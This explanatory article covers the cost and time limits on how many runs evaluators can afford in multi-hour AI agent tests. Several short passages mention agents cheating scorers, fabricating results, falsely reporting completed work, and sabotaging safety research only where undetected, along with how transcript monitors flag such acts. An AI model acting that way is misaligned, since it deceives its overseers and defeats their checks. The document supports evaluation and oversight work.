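# Cost and time limits on the number of runs in multi-hour AI agent evaluations

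## How a budget sets the number of runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and search the web. It reads the results of each action and continues until the task is done. Evaluators test agents by giving them tasks in a controlled computer environment and scoring what they do. Some tests check whether the agent can do the work, while others check for misbehaviour, such as deleting data it had no permission to touch or cheating the scoring program.

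Many such tasks now take an agent hours, and running a frontier model for that long is expensive. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the relatively small number of repetitions evaluators can afford per agent as one of the pressures on present-day evaluation. Whether that number is too small depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

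### One run from start to score

A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the starting state until the attempt ends or reaches a cap. The model only reads and writes text, in units called tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). The scaffold is the software around the model that does everything else. It gives the model tools, keeps its context (the text the model has in front of it at a given moment) and loops until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together. So the same model in a new scaffold is a new agent and needs its own runs.

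At the start of a run, the evaluator prepares the environment, usually an isolated machine or a small simulated network, and gives the agent its instructions. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The scaffold executes the request and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing again. When the context fills up, the scaffold compacts it, typically by replacing older text with a summary. The agent may also delegate parts of the work to sub-agents. Pilditch and colleagues analyze one run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made about 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. A human operator sent it 57 messages, mostly about permissions, and the scaffold compacted its context 8 times. All of this work used almost 13 million tokens but counts statistically as a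 single run.

A stuck agent can run more or less indefinitely, so evaluators set caps. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the institute's Inspect evaluation software, describes caps on clock time, working time, messages, model calls, tokens and dollars. Working time is clock time minus time spent waiting, for instance for a free connection to the model. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It capped each run at 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, and acknowledges that these caps might have been too low for two of the scaffolds.

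A run that hits a cap still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". This rule is reasonable for measuring success but works badly for measuring misbehaviour, because a run that stops in its fourth hour gives no evidence about what the agent would have done in its sixth.

Each run must also be graded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (the full record of the run) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). An agent can end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. Code can check many outcomes cheaply, but a second language model or a person usually has to read the transcript, which often contains the evidence of misbehaviour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 agent actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything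 outside the agent's own workspace. A grader has to find those two among the 98, and a ten-hour run takes much longer to search.

### Tasks, repeats and two kinds of length

A task is a problem with defined inputs and criteria for success. A repeat is another run of the same task by the same agent under the same settings. The total number of runs is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of runs per task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* calculates the total the same way. For example, 200 runs could be 200 tasks attempted once each or 10 tasks attempted 20 times each.

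It is not always clear which of these a published number refers to. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited what AI developers report and found one OpenAI result that counted repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, and the agent passed a task if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Neither denominator counts independent runs drawn from a range of tasks, and treating the two as equivalent gives the wrong answer.

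"Length" is also ambiguous, since it can mean human task length or the time an agent takes. Human task length is the time a skilled person needs for a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation measures it for most of its tasks by paying professionals to attempt the task as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. The result measures how hard the task is, not how long an agent will take. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish exact agent times because they vary so much with the company serving the model and with the set-up.

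A task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent two, but an agent can also take longer than a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated errors can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, and an agent that never finds the solution may well run until it reaches its cap. Some tests limit the agent's time, such as RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that allows up to eight hours of wall-clock time. Even then, the cost does not depend on time alone. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) notes that several agents working in parallel can use more tokens than one agent in the same period.

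The agent's running time determines how long a run occupies a machine, and the tokens it uses account for much of the run's cost. Human task length affects the budget mainly when the evaluator has to pay for human baselines.

### Estimating a rate and excluding one

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how often an agent succeeds, and the true rate is about 50%. Each run adds information, whether the agent succeeds or fails. With 400 independent runs, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. With 40 runs it is about 15 points, which is crude but still enough to tell a good agent from a poor one.

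METR uses only six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, and fits a curve that relates success to human task length. Six runs per task is more adequate than it sounds, because an agent often gets the same result every time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Results varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

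Detecting a smaller difference between agents takes more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement needs about 9 runs per agent, and 36 for a 1-point improvement, so halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Each of these runs is a pass through a whole benchmark, so the number of single attempts is far larger. Evaluators who only care about large differences need far fewer runs.

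Success rates near 0% or 100% are hard to measure with few runs, because an event that happens once in a hundred runs is unlikely to appear in a handful of them. METR does not report the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks and partly because a few broken tasks could dominate the result.

Evaluators hope that misbehaviour is rare. They measure it by the failure rate, which is the probability that one run, drawn from the tested distribution of tasks, contains the failure being counted. A failure is any act that the evaluator counts as a breach of what the agent was asked or permitted to do. An agent that behaves properly but doesn't finish its task has not failed in this sense. A run with five forbidden acts counts once, because all five may stem from one bad decision in the first hour, and counting them separately would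 overstate the evidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that an observed harm rate also depends on how the testers try to provoke the harm, how they sample and how they score. A stricter grader raises the rate without any change in the model. Pooling runs across models can mislead too. When AISI compared two simulated networks for testing hacking skills, it ran seven models 122 times in total. That averages about 17 runs per model, and only those runs bear on that model's failure rate.

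An evaluator trying to show that failures are rarer than some limit will see no failure in nearly all runs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that 400 independent runs are all clean is 67%. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 96%. The most likely result is therefore the same at both rates, even though they differ by a factor of ten. A clean record is evidence against high failure rates, and more runs extend that evidence to lower rates, but it cannot show that the failure never happens. According to Kaur, certifying that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials if the chance of wrongly certifying the agent is to stay below 5%. The same calculation for a rate of 0.1% gives nearly 3,000.

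Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looking for sabotage of safety research by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model graded the transcripts, and people reviewed a subset of those it flagged. They found every case they reviewed to be a false alarm, so the study reports no instance of sabotage. It concludes only that there is "initial evidence" against such a tendency in the newest of the four models. One reason it gives for this caution is that a model might sabotage work only where it was confident of not being caught, which no number of runs would rule out.

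When a result is used to rule out a failure rate, the number of runs is part of the finding. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that a 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule does not even show that there were no failures. Two failures in 500 runs also round to 0%.

### The budget formula

Two things limit the number of runs: money and time. The affordable count is whichever limit is smaller.

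*n* = the smaller of (*B* − *F*) / *c* and (*S* × *H*) / *h*, rounded down to a whole number

- *n* is the number of runs the evaluator can afford.
- *B* is the total money available.
- *F* is the sum of one-off costs, which stay the same however many runs follow (building the tasks, for example, or paying for human baselines).
- *c* is the average cost of one run, including its tokens, its hardware and its grading.
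- *S* is the number of parallel slots, meaning how many runs can go on at once.
- *H* is the number of usable hours before the deadline.
- *h* is the average number of hours that one run occupies a slot. This has to be clock time, because a run that is waiting for the model still holds its slot.

In an invented example used from here on, an evaluator has $50,000 and 14 days, and can keep 20 runs going in parallel. Each run lasts 10 hours and costs $125, including $80 for tokens. There are no one-off costs, so *F* is zero.

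The budget covers 50,000 / 125 = 400 runs. Fourteen days of round-the-clock use is 336 hours, enough for each of the 20 slots to finish 33 ten-hour runs, or 660 in total. Money is the tighter limit, so the count is 400. If all 400 runs are clean and independent, they exclude failure rates above about 0.75% at 95% confidence, as a later section derives.

Whether money or time is the tighter limit depends on the numbers. The 400 runs need 200 hours on 20 slots, a little over eight days, which leaves the evaluator more than five days to deal with failures. With 11 slots instead of 20, there would be time for only 369 runs, so time would become the constraint. Time would also be the constraint if tokens were free. Each run would still cost $45, so the budget would cover 1,111 runs, but there would be time for only 672. The same limit applies if the budget grows. Beyond $84,000, extra money buys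 no further runs unless it also buys slots or days.

Longer runs reduce the number that both the budget and the schedule allow. If each run takes twice as long and costs twice as much, the budget allows 200 runs and the schedule allows 336. One-off costs also reduce the money left for runs, so spending $10,000 on preparing tasks would leave enough for 320 runs at the original price.

A developer can use its own records to compare agents on far more tasks than these counts allow. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. At $125 each, 54,000 runs would cost $6.75 million. The evaluator in the example can afford only 400 runs, or 200 per agent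 when comparing two agents.

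## What the tokens of one long run cost

Tokens account for $80 of the $125 that each run costs in the worked example. In a long run, most of that money pays for the model to repeatedly read the same material, and little of it pays for text the agent writes.

### How the input piles up

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to send it the whole context every time. A turn is one call to the model plus the tool use that follows. On turn 50, the model reads its instructions again, along with everything it wrote in the previous 49 turns and everything its tools returned.

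Suppose each turn adds *m* tokens to the context and the run lasts *T* turns. The scaffold sends *m* tokens on turn 1, 2*m* on turn 2 and *Tm* on the last turn. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses the sum to estimate the bill for a project whose logs recorded only token totals:

total input = *m* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and resends the whole context, a 10-turn run uses 110,000 input tokens and a 100-turn run uses 10.1 million. The longer run uses about 90 times as much input, although its final context is only ten times as long.

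Prompt caching removes much of this cost. When a prompt begins with text the provider has recently processed, the provider reuses that work and charges roughly a tenth of the normal input price for that text, according to *The Harness Effect* (2026). *expensively quadratic*, a blog post by the coding agent maker exe.dev, lists the prices per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 as $5 for fresh input, $6.25 for writing to the cache, $0.50 for reading from it and $25 for output. The cache-read price seems to have held since. *Watch out for cache read costs* describes a 100-turn run of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, with an average context of about 330,000 tokens. Cache reads in that run cost $16.31, or about $0.49 per million tokens.

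The table applies the Opus 4.5 rates to the example above, assuming the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each turn adds.

| Turns | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of the cached cost that goes on re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.68 | $0.30 | 15% |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $51.75 | $7.45 | 66% |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $203.50 | $24.90 | 80% |

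Caching cuts the cost of the 100-turn run by 86%, but even with caching, doubling the run to 200 turns more than triples the cost. Measured savings are smaller. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a PricewaterhouseCoopers study, found that caching reduced costs by 41% to 80% on agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One part of the study varied the number of tool calls from 3 to 50, and shorter runs have less to re-read.

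*TurnCost* (2026) points out that material that enters the context early is especially expensive, because the model re-reads it on every later turn. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file on the first turn of a 200-turn run, writing the file to the cache costs 6 cents and re-reading it costs about a dollar. If the agent opens the file on turn 190 instead, re-reading it costs only 5 cents.

Caches also expire. exe.dev mentions conversations that sat idle for so long that the provider had to write the whole context to the cache again. The same could happen to an agent waiting for a slow training job. With a context of 300,000 tokens, the input for its next turn would then cost $1.88 instead of 15 cents.

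Compaction keeps runs of many hours affordable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used a scaffold that summarised earlier turns whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. If each summary is 10,000 tokens long, the context averages about 70,000 tokens, and 1,000 turns need about 70 million input tokens. Without compaction, the same turns would need a billion.

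### How much the cost varies between runs

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. They had eight models, mostly from 2025, attempt each problem four times. Solving a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the difference. In their cost breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest item in every phase of the work.

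Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, got a different split from 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five problems from the same benchmark. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, with 96% of the input coming from the cache. Smékal warns that the split depends on the provider's prices and on how well caching works. It also depends on the length of the run. Smékal's runs were short, judging by their average cost of about $0.12 to $0.56, which varied with how much reasoning he asked for. In exe.dev's example of a single $12.93 coding session, cache reads made up half of the cost once the context reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. The split for runs of many hours should be closer to that session's than to Smékal's.

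Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30 in tokens, but on average the most expensive of a task's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal, who repeated each setting 15 times, reports a typical spread of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this means that about two-thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.34 of the median. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the average Bai and colleagues found.

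Variation of this size hardly matters for a large evaluation. A spread of 1.34 means a standard deviation of about 30% of the average cost, and over 400 independent runs the uncertainty in the average falls to 1.5%. A few runs at thirty times the normal cost would distort the average more, which is one reason to set a token cap.

Misjudging the average cost is a bigger risk. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from four others, the typical error was 161%. One trial run costing 11 cents reduced the error to 36%, and ten trial runs reduced it only to 25%. Asking the agent for an estimate works badly. Bai and colleagues found that models underestimated their token use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. If tokens in the worked example cost 36% more than planned, each run would cost $153.80 and the budget would cover 325 runs instead of 400.

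More expensive runs aren't reliably more successful. In the study by Bai and colleagues, success rose slightly from the cheapest run of a task to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those every model solved, by about 2 million tokens for Kimi-K2 and under half a million for GPT-5. Runs in which an agent gets stuck are therefore likely to be expensive, which is a problem for evaluators who want to study them.

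### Tokens and human task length

Evaluators choosing tasks usually know how long a person needs for each one, so it would help if human task length predicted token use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that it does. The analysis covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks from AISI, and finds that the tokens needed to solve a task follow a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human task length)^*b*, with *b* between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

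A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *b* is 1, and five times as many if *b* is 0.7.

AISI illustrates the trend with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These numbers rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. Even with *b* at 1, an hour-long task needs 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, not 1,000 times, and a 40-hour week needs 40 times the tokens of an hour. AISI describes the detailed work as forthcoming, so for now the round numbers are too imprecise for budgeting. One of AISI's own tasks, a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones, is closer to the fitted line. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, far fewer than the billions the round numbers imply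 for half a working week.

Each point in AISI's plot is the smallest number of tokens with which any observed agent solved the task, and tasks that no agent solved are left out. The METR data include 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the AISI data include 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. An evaluator pays for average runs by one agent, including the unsuccessful ones, rather than for the cheapest success among many models. The trend line therefore gives something like a minimum cost, and AISI acknowledges that this minimum may move as models improve. AISI also says that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that it has tested the relationship only on software and hacking tasks.

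Bai and colleagues found a much weaker link, with a rank correlation of only 0.32 between human difficulty ratings and token use, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. About 7% of the problems rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. But their problems cover a narrow range, with only three of the 500 rated at more than four hours, and the ratings are estimates of how long a developer would need. Human task length can be a decent guide to cost when comparing a ten-minute task with a ten-hour one, but a poor guide to whether a 30-minute task will cost more than a 60-minute one.

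### What evaluators have paid

Short tasks cost little per run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Most of the tasks were fairly short, such as handling an airline customer's request or fixing a single software problem.

Their nine models varied widely in price. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Someone choosing a model could save money by picking o4-mini, but an evaluator who has to test GPT-5 can't substitute it.

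The scaffold is easier to change. Kapoor and colleagues say that scaffolds affect cost dramatically, and caching is one way this can happen. According to *The Harness Effect*, the share of input that comes from the cache depends on whether the scaffold keeps the earlier part of the prompt identical from turn to turn. In the table above, the same 100-turn run costs $7.45 with caching and $51.75 without it. The drawback of changing the scaffold to save money is that the model in a new scaffold counts as a new agent.

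AISI's hacking tests involve much longer runs. Its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Many runs presumably ended well before the cap. Irregular, a security company that took part in the same research, allowed up to 1,000 turns. Its runs cost under $1 on easy challenges, up to $20 on most harder ones and nearly $100 on a few. AISI concludes that the cost of a single run is manageable and that the expense comes from having to run many tasks several times each.

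For The Last Ones, AISI raised the cap to 100 million tokens. A blog post, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, cites AISI's paper as saying that Claude Opus 4.6's best run cost about $80 and took about 10 hours. These figures are the blogger's, not a direct quotation from AISI, but they are plausible. Turns in the Opus 5 run described earlier took about two minutes each. At that pace, and with the same average context, a ten-hour run would have 300 turns and 99 million input tokens. Re-reading would cost about $50 at $0.50 per million tokens, and output and newly added text would add to that. The worked example's $80 for ten hours is therefore realistic for a model at Opus prices.

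Office work can be expensive over a much shorter time. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has 91 private tasks in which agents prepare financial models, board presentations and similar documents from hundreds of input files. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reported that the average cost per task at launch was about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and more than $31 for Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score. The tasks belong to projects described as lasting several weeks, but the agent attempts each one separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that a task took Fable 5 about 28.5 minutes and GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting about 11 minutes. Fable 5 therefore cost about $65 per hour of running time, compared with $8 per hour for the ten-hour hacking run.

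Artificial Analysis calculates the AA-Briefcase costs, rather than taking them from bills, by multiplying token use by list prices and assuming a representative share of cached input. By July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave $22.30 per task for Fable 5, more than a quarter below the launch figure, and $17.79 for Opus 5, which had overtaken Fable 5. An evaluator budgeting from such figures should check the caching assumptions first.

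Two agents can also use very different numbers of tokens on the same tasks. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the physical layout of analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.2 million tokens per task and scored 0.75, while GLM-5.3 averaged 34.5 million and scored 0.48. An agent with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per run.

The largest runs use far more tokens. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. Even if all those tokens were cache reads at $0.50 per million, the run would cost $500. The worked example's $50,000 would then cover at most 100 such runs, with nothing left for hardware or grading.

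### Whether long runs are getting more expensive

Agents can handle longer tasks every year, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that testing them on those tasks probably costs more as well. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task that the agent completes half the time, divided by the hours a person would need for it. If longer tasks took proportionally more tokens, the hourly cost would stay the same.

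Ord took his data from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how the length of task each model can handle grows with its budget. Each model's hourly cost falls to a lowest point, after which extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains. The lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, and they tended to be higher for models that could handle longer tasks.

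The cost of a single model can rise steeply with task length. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks therefore cost about 25 times as much, despite being less than three times as long. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 per hour, compared with $120 for the human engineers on METR's chart.

Ord calls this evidence "moderate" and acknowledges its weaknesses. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been estimates based on an older model, o1, and he thinks the true costs could be several times lower. The chart includes only a few models, and some of them submitted answers only at the last moment, which distorts the curves. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so the claim that costs are rising over time depends on a correlation between cost and task length.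 All the models he discusses date from 2025 or earlier.

AISI's power law only appears to contradict Ord, because the two analyses measure different things. Its exponent of 1 or less means that the tokens needed per hour of human work stay constant or fall as tasks get longer. But AISI recorded the fewest tokens with which any of several models succeeded at each task, so a long task could be represented by a model for which it was easy. Ord followed one model at a time as it approached the limit of its ability.

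AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extends the length of hacking task that the best current models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. That is 20 times the tokens for 7 times the length, so the tokens spent per human hour nearly triple. This supports Ord's claim that pushing a model to its limit gets disproportionately expensive. It doesn't support his suggestion that agents are close to human costs, at least for hacking. At AISI's maximum of $60 for a run capped at 50 million tokens, a 14-hour task would cost less than $5 per human hour. A model five times as expensive per token would still cost only about $21 per human hour.

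The main argument against a rising trend is that tokens get cheaper, and the cost of a given level of performance is clearly falling. Kapoor and colleagues paid $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, cost $5. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer output tokens to solve a task on four of the six benchmarks they analysed. On AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 for 20% less per task.

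But evaluators mostly test the newest models on tasks near the limit of what those models can do, which is where Ord's argument applies. New models can also cost more per token. Claude Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, according to the blog post on AISI's hacking tests. At that price, the tokens for one run in the worked example would cost $400 instead of $80, and the budget would cover only 112 runs. If token prices instead fell by two-thirds, as they did between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the budget would cover 697 runs, but the 14-day deadline would limit the evaluator to 672.

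## What hardware, grading and human comparison add

The other $45 per run in the worked example pays for the machine the agent works on and for checking what the agent did. These costs are part of *c* in the budget formula. One-off costs, *F*, reduce the number of runs in a different way.

Suppose the evaluator adds $25 of grading to every run. Each run then costs $150, and the budget covers 333 runs instead of 400. Spending $40,000 on a new set of tasks instead would leave $10,000, enough for only 80 runs. But the tasks can be reused. If ten evaluations with the same budget share them, the tasks cost each one $4,000, leaving enough for 368 runs. The cost of the extra grading can't be shared this way, because every new run needs it.

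### Machines

An agent that fixes bugs can usually work on an ordinary server, but one that trains machine-learning models often needs graphics processors (GPUs), which the evaluator pays for by the hour even when the agent isn't using them. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, compares the costs of several test suites of this kind. It assumes that an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, costs $2.50 an hour and that the smaller A10 costs $1.50. All the GPU costs below are estimates based on those prices.

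METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven research problems, each allowing eight hours on one to six H100s. One pass (a single run of every task) therefore takes between 7 × 8 × 1 = 56 and 7 × 8 × 6 = 336 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $140 to $840 per pass, or $20 to $120 per run, excluding the cost of model inference.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each run could last up to 24 hours on one A10 GPU. At that limit, one pass through all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours and costs $2,700 in hardware. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass. Hugging Face puts the total at roughly $5,500, which leaves about $2,800 for tokens, about the same as the hardware cost.

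In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), model use cost far more than hardware. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours and one A10 GPU for each. A 12-hour run with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in model use, compared with $18 for the GPU.

| Suite | Runs in one pass | GPU-hours per run | GPU cost per run, at assumed prices | Model use per run | Grading per run |
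|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | 7 | 8 to 48 | $20 to $120 | – | by code |
| MLE-bench (2024) | 75 | 24 | $36 | about $37 | by code |
| PaperBench (2025) | 20 | 12 | $18 | $400 | $66 or $830 |
| ResearchGym (2026) | 5 | 12 to 24 | $18 to $36 | up to $10 | – |

The token costs of the older suites are a poor guide to the cost of running current models. The GPU-hour figures stay valid longer because they follow from the time limits and change only if the evaluator changes the rules.

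ResearchGym, the most recent of the four, tests whether agents can beat the results of published papers without being shown the papers' methods. According to Hugging Face, each of the five tasks comes with a $10 allowance for model use. Running every task three times, for 24 hours each time, takes 360 GPU-hours, or $540 at the A10 price, compared with at most $150 for the model. Hugging Face estimates the total at $540 to $1,260. The small allowance keeps the suite affordable but limits what it can test. An agent spending $80 evenly over ten hours, as in the worked example, would use up $10 in an hour and a quarter.

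Evaluators can sometimes save on hardware. When Chan and colleagues removed the GPU, an agent built on GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions, compared with 8.7% with a GPU. The difference is within the margin of error, so paying for the GPU brought that agent no measurable benefit, though a more capable agent might make better use of one. A less drastic option is to share GPUs between tasks. *DataMaster* (2026) ran four tasks on each GPU in a 22-competition version of MLE-bench, which cuts the GPU-hours to a quarter as long as the tasks don't slow each other down.

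The time limit doesn't always determine the exact hardware cost. Starace and colleagues did not count time spent retrying failed calls to the model, so a 12-hour run could occupy its GPU for longer than 12 hours. They also gave each agent a key with $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's services, in case a replication needed them. An agent that spent all of it would have roughly tripled the cost of its run.

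### Grading and reading transcripts

RE-Bench and MLE-bench score results with code, which costs very little. Paper replications are harder to score. PaperBench has a rubric for each paper, with an average of 416 pass-or-fail criteria, and a judge model grades them one at a time. The judge receives the paper and the relevant files from the agent's submission again for each criterion, so it processes about 50 million tokens per submission, as many as some agents use in a whole run.

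Grading one submission cost $66 with o3-mini as the judge and about $830 with o1, more than twice the cost of running the agent. Starace and colleagues compared both judges with human graders using the F1 score, which penalises both false passes and false fails and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The scores were 0.83 for o3-mini and 0.84 for o1. They assumed a human expert would need 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, although their first attempts at manual grading took "tens of hours" per paper.

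The worked example's $50,000 would cover 103 PaperBench runs, including GPU costs, with o3-mini as the judge, 40 with o1 and 30 with human graders. The choice of grader alone can cut the number of runs by more than two-thirds. As a judge, o1 scores only a hundredth of a point higher than o3-mini, which hardly seems worth losing 63 runs.

OpenAI also offers a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. Grading falls to $10, and OpenAI expects runs to take half as long, so each graded run would cost about $210. But scores on the two versions correlate at only 0.48 for o1. The cheaper version is even less suitable for studying fabricated results, because it doesn't require agents to produce results and so removes the incentive to fabricate them.

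An evaluator looking for misbehaviour also has to pay for reading the transcript, and that cost grows in proportion to the transcript's length. Suppose a ten-hour run has 300 turns of 2,000 tokens each, as in the earlier examples, which makes a transcript of 600,000 tokens. At $5 per million input tokens, a grading model can read it once for $3. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 hours, which costs $3,000 at $100 an hour.

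The cost of grading with a model depends heavily on how many times it reads the transcript. Checking for five kinds of failure in separate passes raises the $3 to $15. PaperBench's judge is expensive because it rereads the material for each of several hundred criteria.

People can't read everything at these prices, so evaluators generally use software to select what people should read. PaperBench forbids agents from visiting some websites, such as those hosting the original authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for those addresses and had people check the passages around each match. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs, about 1.5%, and gave those runs a score of zero. Such a search costs almost nothing, but it finds only violations that leave a known string of text in the logs. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the logs for less predictable violations, such as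 an agent writing its predictions by hand instead of training a model. They inspected the flagged cases manually and found no rule-breaking.

METR flags possible cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, after which several human reviewers examine each flagged run. The cost of human review then depends on how many runs get flagged, how long each takes to check and how many people check it:

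human review cost per run = share of runs flagged × hours per flagged run × number of reviewers × hourly pay

False alarms can easily account for most of this cost. If an agent fails in 1 run out of 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags 5% of clean runs, 400 runs will produce about 20 false alarms and, on average, 0.4 real failures. In AISI's sabotage study, every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. An evaluator testing a well-behaved agent should expect to spend the entire human-review budget on false alarms. A less sensitive grader would save money but miss more real failures, a problem discussed in a later section.

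### Building tasks and timing people

Building tasks is often the largest one-off cost. Each PaperBench rubric took "many tens of hours" of labour and involved two engineers and one of the paper's original authors. If each rubric took 50 hours at $100 an hour, the 20 rubrics would have cost $100,000, twice the budget in the worked example.

In 2024, METR's call for tasks, *Bounty*, offered outside developers a base price of three times the cost of having a person complete the task. If that person is paid $100 an hour, the base price is $2,400 for an eight-hour task and $12,000 for a 40-hour one. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says that creating tasks is still more expensive and difficult than timing people on them.

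Timing people is also expensive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It used 558 human baselines from RE-Bench and HCAST, METR's suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

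The baselines took 2,529 hours, including some very short tasks that METR's own staff attempted. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated job advert, offers a base rate of $100 an hour. At that rate, the baselines would have cost about $250,000 before bonuses. The actual cost may have been lower, because the advert mentions a recent pay rise. In his interview, Rein estimated that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands.

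Much of this money pays for attempts that yield no usable completion time. On the HCAST tasks, about 460 attempts produced 286 successful baselines, and the other 38% failed or had some other problem. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues think many of the failures had little to do with how hard the tasks were. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up to move on to tasks they expected to pay more.

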